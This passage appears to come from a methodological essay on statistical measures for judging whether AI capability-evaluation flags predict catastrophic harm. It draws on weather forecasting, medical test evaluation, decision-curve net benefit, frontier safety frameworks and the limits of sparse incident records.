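If the ordinary relative risk, R, and R* both rank one comparison above another, the paper proves that the risk difference and the odds ratio do so as well. For risks that rise after a flag, a few lines of algebra show why. The odds ratio is R × R*, and the risk difference satisfies

1 / risk difference = 1 + 1 / (R − 1) + 1 / (R* − 1)

An increase in either ratio reduces the right side and so raises the risk difference. At a base rate of 0.1%, R is 394 for A and 41 for B, while R* is 1.005 for A and 1.029 for B. The two ratios rank A and B in opposite orders, so agreement is not guaranteed. The paper recommends reporting the relative risk for both outcomes and discussing any disagreement between them. For rare harms, R* − 1 nearly equals the risk difference, so an evaluator who followed this advice would in effect report both the ratio and the difference.

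### Comparing flags for two different harms

An evaluator may also want to compare flags for different harms. In the next example, each evaluation flags 10% of cases.

| | First harm | Second harm |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a flag | 1% | 1 in a million |
| Risk after a flag | 2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Relative risk | 2 | 100 |
| Risk difference (points) | 1 | 0.0099 |
| Factual support | 0.29 | 0.80 |

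In this example, factual support ranks the evaluations in the same order as relative risk and in the opposite order to risk difference. The second flag is much better at separating dangerous cases from the rest, but per million flagged cases it is associated with only 99 additional harms, compared with 10,000 for the first. These counts treat the two harms as equally bad. If one occurrence of the second harm does more than about 101 times as much damage as one of the first, the second flag is associated with the greater additional loss.

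For rare harms, the likelihood ratio is approximately r / b. Since b is qr + (1 − q)w, dividing top and bottom by w gives

Likelihood ratio ≈ relative risk / [1 + q × (relative risk − 1)]

When the share of cases flagged is the same for both harms, the likelihood ratio rises with the relative risk, so factual support and relative risk must give the same ranking. If the shares differ, the rankings can differ too. Suppose the second evaluation flagged 60% of cases, with the same two risks as before. Its factual support would drop to 0.25, below the 0.29 for the first harm, although its relative risk would still be 100.

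So factual support nearly always agrees with the risk difference for one very rare harm, but it agrees with the relative risk for two rare harms with equal shares flagged.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast whether tornadoes would form in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the results for March to May.

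| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley judged his tornado forecasts by the percentage that were correct, which was 96.6%. Within two months, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. The percentage of correct forecasts is a poor measure of forecasting skill when nearly all cases are uneventful.

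The three measures are less misleading. A tornado followed 28% of the tornado forecasts and 0.85% of the others, giving a relative risk of 33 and a risk difference of 27 percentage points. Finley caught 55% of the tornadoes and had a false-alarm rate of 2.6%, so factual support was 0.91. The odds ratio was 45. A teaching page, CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, wrongly interprets this as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit instead of a false alarm. There were 28 hits and 72 false alarms, so those odds were actually 28 to 72. The mistake is understandable, but it would be serious if made about a capability flag.

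Murphy also breaks the results down by month and length of forecast, and two of the periods show the same reversal as A and B.

| Eight-hour forecasts | April | May |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecasts | 25 | 10 |
| Followed by a tornado | 11 (44%) | 8 (80%) |
| Forecasts of no tornado | 909 | 548 |
| Followed by a tornado | 3 (0.33%) | 6 (1.1%) |
| Relative risk | 133 | 73 |
| Risk difference (points) | 44 | 79 |
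| Factual support | 0.96 | 0.99 |

April has the higher relative risk, but May is higher on the other two measures. The base rates differ slightly, at 1.5% in April and 2.5% in May, so the comparison is not quite at one base rate. April's higher relative risk also depends on a few tornadoes. If six of its forecasts of no tornado had been wrong instead of three, its relative risk would have been about 67, below May's. The approximate 95% confidence intervals for relative risk, 40 to 450 for April and 31 to 170 for May, overlap heavily. Anyone ranking capability evaluations by relative risk would face the same problem, with even fewer recorded harms among unflagged models.

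Finley forecast almost twice as many tornadoes as observers reported. In *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, Stephenson (2000) considers what would have happened if Finley had withdrawn about half of his tornado forecasts by coin toss. He would have had 14 hits, 37 false alarms and 37 misses. The relative risk falls from 33 to 20, because the withdrawn hits become misses. The risk difference only drops from 27 to 26 percentage points, and factual support is unchanged except for rounding. Of the three measures, only the relative risk clearly shows that Finley would have predicted half as many of the tornadoes that occurred.

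Unreported tornadoes would also greatly affect the ratio. Finley considered his network of just over 800 reporting stations too sparse for the area. If another 23 tornadoes went unseen after forecasts of no tornado, the true relative risk was 16 instead of 33, while the risk difference was still 26 points.

The count of uneventful cases can also distort some measures. Glahn (2005) observes that nobody knows how many times modern forecasters correctly gave no tornado warning, and that this number would dominate any score that used it. Doubling Finley's 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado would double his relative risk to about 66 and raise factual support from 0.91 to 0.95, but the risk difference would rise by less than half a percentage point. Adding harmless, unflagged models to a set of AI models therefore inflates both relative risk and factual support.

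### Measures designed for rare events

Forecasters often study rarity by changing the definition of the event, for example from 5 mm of rain to 20 mm. Heavy rain may be harder to predict than light rain, so this usually changes the hit and false-alarm rates as well as the base rate. With AI, if fewer people attempt the same kinds of attack, harms become rarer but the hit rate may stay the same. But if the analyst raises the minimum death toll from 100 to 100,000, the evaluation may catch a different share of the harms.

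Göber and colleagues found that as they raised the rainfall threshold, the odds ratio increased while another standard score, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, fell towards zero. (The philosopher Charles Peirce proposed this second score in 1884, in response to Finley, and it is the same as Nozick's measure of support.) Göber and colleagues trusted the odds ratio and suggested that heavy rain has clearer precursors. In *The extreme dependency score*, Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) showed that this pattern is expected from any forecasts with some skill whose hit rate gradually declines as the event becomes rarer.

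They assumed that the number of forecast events stays in proportion to the number of actual events, and that the hit rate follows a power law:

s ≈ κ × b^δ

Here κ is a constant, and δ determines how fast the hit rate falls. The hit rate doesn't fall at all if δ is 0, and it falls as fast as it would for random forecasts if δ is 1. For six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland, Stephenson and colleagues estimated a δ of 0.21 for the Met Office's forecasts and 0.48 for "persistence" forecasts, which assume that the next six hours will be like the previous six. The next table uses these two values and, for simplicity, sets κ to 1 and assumes that events are forecast as often as they occur. Its last column is an index explained below.

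| Forecasts | Base rate | Hit rate | Relative risk | Risk difference (points) | Factual support | Extremal dependence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met Office | 1% | 38% | 61 | 37 | 0.968 | 0.68 |
| Met Office | 0.01% | 14% | 1,690 | 14 | 0.999 | 0.66 |
| Persistence | 1% | 11% | 12 | 10 | 0.848 | 0.36 |
| Persistence | 0.01% | 1.2% | 122 | 1.2 | 0.984 | 0.35 |

As the event becomes rarer, the relative risk grows without limit, the risk difference shrinks to zero, and factual support approaches 1. This happens for both sets of forecasts, although the Met Office's are better throughout, so none of the three measures approaches a value that distinguishes the two sets.

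Stephenson and colleagues therefore proposed a score that depends on how fast the hit rate falls:

Extreme dependency score = (log b − log s) / (log b + log s)

If s is b^δ, this equals (1 − δ) / (1 + δ) at every base rate. Random forecasts with the right frequency score 0, and perfect ones score 1. But the formula ignores false alarms, so someone who forecasts the event every time also scores 1. Ferro and Stephenson corrected this by replacing the base rate with the false-alarm rate:

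Extremal dependence index = (log a − log s) / (log a + log s)

The index is base-rate independent in their sense, and the last column shows that it settles at a useful value as the event becomes rarer. They also gave a symmetric version, which treats the event and its absence alike. Finley's forecasts score 0.72 on the first index and 0.75 on the symmetric version.

Applying the index directly to the two invented evaluations gives 0.99 for A and 0.59 for B. The symmetric version gives 0.93 and 0.61. Both versions rank A first, as relative risk does, even though they depend on the same two rates as factual support.

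This result does not show that A is the better evaluation. Ferro and Stephenson stress that one should first recalibrate the forecasts, so that they predict the event as often as it occurs. At a base rate of 0.1%, A flags cases about 200 times as often as harm occurs, and B about ten times as often. Recalibrating them would mean raising their thresholds until flags were as rare as harms, which requires knowing the base rate. If the harm occurs in 1 in 100,000 cases and there are 200 models to test, a recalibrated evaluation would produce an expected 0.002 flags, so in practice it would flag no model.

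Another problem is that the index stays constant only when the hit rate is a fixed power of the false-alarm rate. It can therefore summarise a whole test only if changing the threshold preserves that relationship. If the relationship held, lowering B's threshold until its false-alarm rate reached 20% would raise its hit rate to about 66%, far below A's 99%. But if A and B are the same test with different thresholds, a good summary of that test should have the same value for both, and the index is 0.99 for A and 0.59 for B.

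The index also does not discourage evaluators from flagging almost everything. It equals 1, a perfect score, whenever there are no misses and at least one harmless case goes unflagged. An evaluation that flags every harm and 99% of harmless cases therefore gets a perfect score, even though it is nearly worthless. The symmetric version is undefined if any of the four cells is empty, which is likely when harms are few. Forecasters have not agreed on a measure for rare events either, and Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, treat the subject as having conceptual as well as statistical difficulties.

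The indices might still help when a harm varies in size and small cases are common. An analyst with data on thousands of minor cyber incidents could measure how the hit rate changes as the minimum damage rises from $10,000 to $100,000 and then to $1 million. Stephenson and colleagues describe a related statistical model that extrapolates such a trend to events rarer than any on record. The extrapolation is reasonable only if large incidents arise in much the same way as small ones. That may be true of fraud or ransomware, but there is no comparable series of small engineered epidemics to extrapolate from.

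## Choosing by the cost of missed harms and false alarms

At a base rate of 0.1%, evaluation A misses far fewer harms than evaluation B but raises 20 times as many false alarms. Which record is better depends on how bad each kind of error is, and none of the three measures reflects this. Instead of a single measure, evaluators could report both the risk after a flag and the risk without one. Whoever has to act would then weigh these risks against the consequences of each kind of error.

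### Reporting absolute and relative measures together

Philosophers of medicine have debated a similar proposal. Stegenga advises researchers to always report absolute measures but only sometimes relative ones. Hoefer and Krauss (2021), in *Measures of effectiveness in medical research*, argue for reporting both whenever feasible. In their example, a vaccine cuts a traveller's risk of catching a rare tropical disease from 1.5% to 0.3%. The disease kills or disables people for life, but if her doctor tells her only that the vaccine lowers her risk by 1.2 percentage points, the benefit may sound too small to bother with. Hoefer and Krauss think she would be much more likely to take the vaccine if she also heard that the relative reduction is 80%.

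They also criticise Stegenga's use of the alendronate trial, in which hip fractures fell from 2% to 1%. The trial's main target was vertebral fractures, which fell from 15% to 8%. The relative reduction is about the same for both outcomes, but the absolute reduction is seven times as large for vertebral fractures, so a reader who saw only the hip figures would underrate the drug.

In *Red herrings about relative measures*, Stegenga replies that he used the hip fractures only as an illustration, and that Hoefer and Krauss ignore the expected-utility proof that the difference in risk is enough to choose between two treatments. If the vaccine has no downsides, any reduction in risk justifies taking it. If it does have downsides, the traveller has to compare them with the difference. He thinks that quoting the 80% to make her more likely to accept steers her decision. He also denies that omitting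 a ratio withholds data, since a ratio is only one of infinitely many summaries of the data.

Stegenga is right about what the decision requires, but the example supports giving the traveller the two risks themselves, 1.5% without vaccination and 0.3% with it. She could not learn the remaining 0.3% risk from either measure alone. She could work it out from both together, because 1.2 points is 80% of 1.5%. Reporting both measures therefore gives the same information as reporting both risks, but leaves the arithmetic to the reader.

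A guideline may not be enough to change what researchers publish. The *New England Journal of Medicine* asks authors to give absolute counts or rates before relative risks. Yet Stegenga cites an analysis that found that, in the six most-cited medical journals, only about a third of trials with yes-or-no outcomes reported an absolute measure. The proportion was substantially lower in the *New England Journal*.

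### Comparing evaluations of different models

The proof covers a choice between the two arms of one trial, but Jäntgen points out in *How to measure effect sizes for rational decision-making* that it doesn't extend to treatments from different trials. If one trial compared treatment A with a control treatment A′, and another compared B with B′, a patient choosing between A and B needs P(Y | A) − P(Y | B), which neither trial's risk difference gives her.

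The same problem arises when evaluators test different populations of models. For example, one evaluation might cover models available only to vetted businesses, while another covers public chatbots.

| | Business models | Public chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a flag | 0.01% | 0.10% |
| Risk after a flag | 0.03% | 0.11% |
| Relative risk | 3 | 1.1 |
| Risk difference (points) | 0.02 | 0.01 |

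A regulator that can withdraw only one of the two flagged models, at the same cost, should withdraw the chatbot. The business model has the higher relative risk and risk difference, but withdrawal removes a model's whole risk, which is 0.11% for the chatbot and 0.03% for the business model. If the regulator instead has a safeguard that blocks only the flagged capability, it should apply it to the business model, provided the risk difference is that capability's true effect. The safeguard would then remove 0.02 percentage points of risk from the business model and 0.01 from the chatbot.

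Jäntgen considers a patient choosing between treatments A and B, which were tested in separate trials. If the patient knows nothing about the control groups' risks, neither risk differences (an absolute measure) nor risk ratios (a relative one) are enough to choose. If she knows those risks, she can work out the risks under A and B from either measure. If she knows only that the two control groups had the same risk, the differences are enough, but the ratios generally are not unless the treatments cost the same. Jäntgen concludes that absolute measures are never worse than relative ones for making a choice, and that the underlying risks are always enough.

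In medicine, researchers can help make the control risks equal by using the same placebo in both trials. This does not work for capability flags, because each evaluation's comparison group is the models it left unflagged. Even when A and B test the same models, the risk among unflagged models is 0.00125% for A and 0.0707% for B. Evaluators would need a fixed comparison group, such as a set of older models they all regard as safe.

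The problem matters less for strong flags. If the relative risk is at least 20, the risk difference is within 5% of the risk after a flag, so a regulator could compare risk differences from separate populations without much error.

### Net benefit

The two risks show what a flag means, but choosing between evaluations also requires weighing missed harms against false alarms. Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006) introduced a way to do this for medical tests, based on the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment.

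*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) illustrates the method with prostate biopsies. Suppose a doctor would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. Her threshold probability is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so she treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In the paper's hypothetical study, 10% of the men have such a cancer, and a test detects 40% of the cancers with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Among 1,000 men, the test finds 40 cancers and leads to 90 unnecessary biopsies. Because nine unnecessary biopsies offset one cancer found, the 90 offset ten, leaving a net benefit of 30. Biopsying every man would find all 100 cancers but cause 900 unnecessary biopsies, for a net benefit of zero.

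For a capability flag, let t be the probability of harm at which safeguards become worth their cost. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, derive such a threshold from gains and losses. If safeguards bring a gain G in a case that would otherwise end in harm, and cost c in a harmless case, then adding them at a probability of harm p is worthwhile when

p × G > (1 − p) × c

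The two sides are equal when p is t, so

t / (1 − t) = c / G

If the harm would cause a loss L and the safeguards prevent a share e of such harms, then G is eL − c, and the threshold simplifies to

t = c / (eL)

A less effective safeguard needs a higher probability of harm to justify it. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that has a 1% risk of a side effect as bad as the heart attack it may prevent. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, it is worth taking only if the patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it cuts that risk by a fifth, the threshold is 5%.

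Net benefit credits each hit with 1 and charges each false alarm t/(1 − t):

Net benefit = hit rate × base rate − false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate) × t / (1 − t)

A decision curve plots net benefit against t. It also shows lines for always acting and never acting, since a test is useful only if it does better than both.

### The verdict on A and B

Suppose the harm would cost $100 billion and safeguards would prevent it 90% of the time. The table gives the net benefit per million cases for several yearly costs of safeguards per model. These costs include the value of the legitimate use that safeguards block. The base rate is still 0.1%, and the net benefit of having no safeguards is always zero.

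| Cost per model | t | Safeguards on every model | Evaluation A | Evaluation B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 0.0006% | 994 | 989 | 300 | Every model |
| $10 million | 0.011% | 889 | 968 | 299 | A |
| $200 million | 0.22% | −1,225 | 545 | 278 | A |
| $1 billion | 1.1% | −10,225 | −1,255 | 188 | B |
| $3 billion | 3.3% | −33,448 | −5,900 | −44 | No model |

A is the best choice when t is between about 0.001% and 0.36%, and B is best between 0.36% and 2.9%. Below 0.001%, even models that A did not flag are risky enough to need safeguards. Above 2.9%, a flag from A or B is not enough reason to add safeguards.

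Safeguards that cost $10 million per model are worth an average of $87 million a year per model assessed if the developer follows A, and $27 million if it follows B. Putting them on every model would be worth $80 million.

None of the three measures shows that the better choice depends on what the safeguards cost. Whatever the cost, A has the higher relative risk, and B has the higher risk difference and factual support. Choosing by relative risk would therefore be right at $10 million but wrong at $1 billion, and the reverse is true of the other two measures. The measures also don't show when it would be better to ignore the evaluations and treat every model alike.

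The limits of the overall range come directly from the risks with and without a flag. Acting on A's flags is better than applying safeguards to every model once t exceeds A's risk without a flag (0.00125%), and acting on B's flags is worthwhile as long as t is below B's risk after a flag (2.9%). Calculating the switch from A to B at 0.36% also requires the share of cases that each evaluation flags. A flags 190,500 more cases than B and catches 690 more harms, so the extra flags are worth having only if 690 in 190,500, or 0.36%, is a high enough rate of harm to justify safeguards. Evaluators should therefore report the share of cases flagged as well as the two risks.

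For rare harms, the switching points are nearly fixed multiples of the base rate. A is best when t is between 1/80 of the base rate and 3.6 times it, and B is best when t is between 3.6 and 30 times the base rate. If t equals the base rate, net benefit is the base rate multiplied by Peirce's score (the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate). Peirce's score is 0.79 for A and 0.29 for B. Choosing A on that basis is right for anyone whose threshold is close to the base rate, but can be wrong for others.

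Rousson and Zumbrunn show how quickly this can happen, using data on 4,658 people, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. They turned a statistical model into a yes-or-no test by choosing the cut-off with the best Peirce score, a predicted risk of 30.6%. The test was useful for doctors whose own threshold for treating a patient was near that figure. As the threshold moved away in either direction, the test soon did worse than treating everyone or treating no one. A developer's flag has the same limitation because the developer sets a single cut-off for users who may weigh missed harms and false alarms very differently.

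Running the evaluation also takes money and effort. To account for this, Vickers and colleagues suggest estimating the most cases one would put through a perfect test to find one true case, and subtracting the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. If a developer would run a perfect evaluation on at most 10,000 models to find one that leads to harm, the deduction is 1 in 10,000, or 100 per million. With safeguards at $1 billion, B's net benefit falls from 188 to 88 per million. The deduction could erase the whole advantage of an evaluation that needs months of laboratory work.

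### When people dispute the costs

People disagree about how much harm an epidemic would do and how valuable the research that safeguards would block is, so they may not agree on a single threshold. Vickers and colleagues recommend first agreeing on a reasonable range of thresholds, then checking whether one test has the highest net benefit throughout that range. For prostate biopsies, they consider any threshold above 20% unreasonable. An evaluator who looked at the net-benefit curve before choosing the range could pick a range that favours its own test.

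This works well when the switching points are far apart. With safeguards that cost $10 million and prevent 90% of harms, A is the best choice whether the harm would cost $4 billion or $800 billion. But someone who thinks it would cost $10 trillion should want safeguards on every model, at least if the base rate is 0.1%.

Uncertainty about the base rate is a bigger problem. With the same safeguards and a loss of $100 billion, t is 0.011%. A is then the best choice if the base rate is 1 in 10,000, B if it is 1 in 100,000, and neither if it is 1 in 10 million. Factual support would be the same in all three cases, which is its main attraction, but the developer could not use it to decide what to do in any of them.

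A more basic objection is that nobody can state a threshold for a catastrophe. If the loss is the death of most of humanity, some people will refuse to assign it a number, and others will choose one so large that t is practically zero. Vickers and colleagues answer a milder version of this objection by pointing out that nobody can use a test to make a decision without some threshold. A patient who learns that his risk is 40% can't use that number to decide on a biopsy if he has no idea whether it is high or low.

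A developer that adds safeguards only to models flagged by A acts as if it had a threshold t between A's two risks, 0.00125% and 0.49%. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), risk thresholds are often implicit in companies' decisions to restrict access, add monitoring or delay a release. But a developer that has never estimated the two risks may just be following its own procedure, and its behaviour is then weak evidence of what risk it would accept.

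A regulator that still wants one number to compare evaluations or companies can use net benefit if it fixes the threshold t in advance. The highest possible net benefit equals the base rate, so dividing by the base rate gives a score with a maximum of 100%. At a threshold of 0.1%, A scores 79% and B 29%. At 1%, A scores −103% and B 20%. A company could object to the chosen threshold, but the regulator would at least have stated how it weighs missed harms against false alarms, whereas relative risk and factual support leave that weighting implicit in their formulas.

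### Do safety frameworks state a probability of harm?

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that developers state the risk they will tolerate as probability times severity per unit of time, such as a maximum percentage chance of a given amount of economic damage per year. Where severity is hard to quantify, they could describe a harmful scenario and limit its probability. This limit would give evaluators a probability to compare with the risk after a flag, although it would not be the same as t, which depends on what the safeguards cost.

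No major developer had adopted this proposal by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed twelve companies' frameworks and found none that expressed risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability. Several included parts of such a measure. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not say what probability of it would be acceptable. xAI set its threshold at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. NVIDIA scored risks by likelihood, severity and observability, but apparently did not connect the scores to specific scenarios.

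Some frameworks contain percentages that a reader could mistake for probabilities of harm. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes two thresholds in xAI's August 2025 framework. Models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Both thresholds are rates of behaviour on a test and aren't tied to a scenario in which somebody is hurt.

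The newer frameworks from Google and Meta don't use probabilities of harm as thresholds either. Google's 2026 framework uses critical capability levels. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* defines its thresholds by how much a model would contribute to a scenario that could end in catastrophe. For weapons, it uses the uplift the model provides.

The industry says the estimates are not good enough. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) accepts that a risk threshold has the most direct link to effects on society. It notes that aviation regulators can set such thresholds because they have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail. There is little historical data on AI, and models may fail in new ways. The Forum therefore regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise until better methods exist.

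This is a good reason not to base a release decision on a single estimated probability, but a weaker reason to leave out the acceptable probability, t. A company can say what risk it would accept without knowing the actual risk. OpenAI's definition of severe harm already gives a size for the loss. Calculating t also requires the cost of the safeguards, which a company can estimate better than anyone else, and their effectiveness. If the loss is $300 billion and safeguards that prevent 90% of such harms cost $10 million a year, t is about 0.004%. None of the twelve frameworks gave a firm numerical target for safeguards, such as a limit on how often users may succeed in getting around them.

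## What the record of real incidents can and cannot estimate

Even a short record of incidents is informative, including one in which the harm has never happened, although the Frontier Model Forum objects to risk thresholds partly because there is little historical data on AI. How informative the record is depends on which measure the analyst wants to estimate.

### When the harm has never happened

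As far as anyone knows, nobody has yet used an AI model to cause an epidemic. Suppose that 200 flagged models have each been in use for a year without leading to one. If the yearly risk per model is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% when p is 1.5%, so at the 95% confidence level the risk could be as high as 1.5%. For n cases without harm, the upper limit solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

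p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well when n is above 30. It gives an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate, since 200 model-years without an epidemic would also be likely if the risk were one in a billion. Drug companies use the rule for side effects that did not appear in their trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make such a side effect look more common than it is. To show that the risk is below 1 in 100,000, developers would need 300,000 model-years without an epidemic. With 200 flagged models in use at a time, that would take 1,500 years.

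When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many people they studied for how long. Both questions matter here. If investigators would trace only half of AI-assisted epidemics to the model involved, the upper limit on the risk doubles to 3%. And 200 models in use in the same year are exposed to the same few would-be attackers. If none of those attackers happened to try that year, all 200 models would have clean records for the same reason, so they can't be counted as 200 independent observations. In the extreme case where the whole year counts as a single observation, the upper limit is 95%, which is too high to be useful.

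Suppose another 800 unflagged models also have a clean record, so their risk is at most about 0.4%. The risk difference is then roughly between −0.4 and 1.5 percentage points. The relative risk and the hit rate are both zero divided by zero, so they are undefined, and so is factual support, which depends on the hit rate. A clean record therefore limits only the risk difference, and only loosely, since the upper limit of 1.5 points is about 80 times the difference between a yearly risk of 20 in 100,000 and one of 1 in 100,000.

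### How long it would take to see a difference

Once harms occur, an analyst can compare the two groups, but needs enough cases to tell a real difference from chance. *Statistical primer* gives a standard formula for the number of cases in each group:

n = [z₁ × √(2m(1 − m)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two risks, and m is their average. Setting z₁ to 1.960 gives a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level), and setting z₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the power).

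The formula gives about 970 cases per group as the number needed to distinguish a yearly risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5%. If a case is a calendar year, that means 970 years with a flagged model available and another 970 without one. If a case is one model deployed for one year, and 20 flagged and 20 unflagged models are in use at a time, the comparison takes just under 50 years. By then, the tests and models would have little in common with those at the start.

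The 970 unflagged cases would contain about three harms and the 970 flagged ones about 15. For rare harms, the formula can be rewritten in terms of the total number of harms needed, which depends only on the relative risk, R:

Harms needed ≈ 7.9 × [(R + 1) / (R − 1)]²

| Relative risk | Harms needed | Model-years needed in each group, if the unflagged risk is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71 | 2.4 million |
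| 5 | 18 | 290,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 46,000 |

With so few harms the formula is only rough, but it shows why observation can't establish how well an evaluation predicts catastrophes. Even a very good evaluation, with a relative risk of 20, would take about ten epidemics to validate.

### When no unflagged model has caused harm

Suppose harm has followed 3 of 200 flagged models and none of 100 unflagged ones. The risk difference is 1.5 percentage points, but the relative risk is undefined because its denominator is zero. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* lists the usual solutions. A researcher can report only the risk difference, use Bayesian methods, or apply a continuity correction, which adds a small number to each cell of the table.

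Adding 0.5 to each cell, a common choice, gives a relative risk of 3.5. Adding 0.1 gives 16, and adding 0.01 gives 150, so the relative risk depends almost entirely on the correction. The risk difference changes much less, from 1.25 points with a correction of 0.5 to 1.45 points with 0.1.

Factual support doesn't need a correction in this example. All three harms followed a flag, so the hit rate is 100%, and 197 of the 297 harmless cases were flagged, so the false-alarm rate is 66%. Factual support is therefore 0.20. But with only three harms, the hit rate could be as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level. Factual support would then be −0.29, so the analyst can't be sure that a flag is evidence of harm.

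### Starting from the incidents

Epidemiologists often study rare diseases with case-control studies, which compare people who already have the disease with a sample of people who don't. An analyst could do the same with capability flags by collecting the known harmful cases and a sample of harmless ones, then checking what share of each the evaluation had flagged. Those shares are the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

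The invented table of 1,000 cases contains ten harms, eight of which followed a flag. If the analyst keeps all ten and samples 100 of the 990 harmless cases, the expected counts are as follows.

| | Harm | No harm (sample) |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 8 | 10 |
| No flag | 2 | 90 |

The odds ratio is (8 × 90) / (2 × 10), or 36, the same as in the full table, and factual support is still 0.78. But 8 of the 18 flagged cases are harmful, which suggests that a flagged case has a 44% chance of being harmful, when the true figure is 7.5%. The error arises because the analyst kept every harmful case but only about a tenth of the harmless ones.

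*Excess Relative Risk as an Effect Measure in Case-Control Studies* confirms that the risk difference can't be calculated from the sample, because it too requires the base rate.

Relative risk can sometimes be approximated. Rosendaal and Reitsma (2006) note in *Authors' Reply* that a case-control study can't estimate the two risks directly, but that its odds ratio is close to the relative risk when the risks are low. In the invented table, the odds ratio is 36 and the relative risk is 33.

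A nested case-control study can recover the absolute risks, because researchers draw its sample from a group they have already counted. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* explains that ordinary case-control studies can't provide these risks because the cases come from a population of unknown size. If the analyst knew that there were 990 harmless cases, each of the 100 sampled ones would stand for 9.9. The ten flagged ones would stand for 99, which restores the figure of 8 in 107 for the risk after a flag. For AI, this would require a register of every model in use, with its evaluation results.

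Selecting cases by outcome also makes bias more likely. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes how researchers tend to choose unusually ill patients and unusually healthy comparison subjects, which makes a test look better than it is. It cites a review of 184 studies by Lijmer and colleagues, in which case-control designs tended to overstate a test's performance threefold. Medical researchers therefore mostly avoid the design, but they may have to use it when a condition is rare. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues report in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* that they felt compelled to use it in a study of hearing screening for schoolchildren because the condition was so uncommon.

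For AI incidents, the most worrying bias probably comes from monitoring. Developers are likely to watch flagged models more closely and so discover more of the harm they cause. Suppose that flagged and unflagged models each cause five harms, and that investigators trace four of the harms from flagged models but only one from unflagged models. The true hit rate is 50%, but the rate calculated from traced harms is 80%. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, factual support would appear to be 0.60 instead of 0.43.

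### How safeguards hide a good evaluation

Effective safeguards can make an evaluation's flags look like poor predictors of harm. In the next example, an evaluation flags 1,000 of 2,000 models, and developers then protect every flagged model with safeguards that stop 90% of harms.

| | No safeguards | Safeguards on flagged models |
|---|---|---|
| Harms among flagged models | 20 | 2 |
| Harms among unflagged models | 2 | 2 |
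| Relative risk | 10 | 1 |
| Risk difference (points) | 1.8 | 0 |
| Factual support | 0.29 | 0 |

On all three measures, the evaluation now looks worthless, although it identified the dangerous models and prevented 18 harms. The observed relative risk is the original relative risk multiplied by the share of harms that the safeguards fail to stop. If the safeguards stopped 95% of harms, the observed relative risk would be 0.5, and a flag would look like a sign of safety. An analyst who knew the share could work out the original relative risk, but for epidemics there are only forecasts of what safeguards would achieve.

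Medical researchers know this problem well. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, describe a hospital system that predicts septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its alerts led doctors to order antibiotics sooner, and fewer patients died. But if an alert leads to treatment that prevents the shock, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, conclude that the better a model and the resulting treatment are at improving outcomes, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate.

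van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out what a change in performance means in a simple setting. Patients differ in one yes-or-no characteristic, doctors used to treat nobody, and they now treat those with a high predicted risk. If the model becomes worse at separating patients who have the bad outcome from those who don't, the treatment helped. If it becomes better at this, the treatment did harm. They also prove that a model whose predicted risks match the observed ones both before and after doctors start to act on it is useless for deciding on treatment, because using it has changed nothing.

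A regulator should therefore not abandon an evaluation just because flagged models cause no more harm than others. The relative risk of 1 in the example above could mean that the evaluation was good and the safeguards worked, but it would also result if the evaluation predicted nothing and the safeguards did nothing.

Comparing the periods before and after the safeguards might help separate these explanations. But a 2023 preprint of the same paper warns that other policies may change at the same time and that outcomes may already be following a trend. Both problems are likely with AI, where new models and new attack tools appear every few months.

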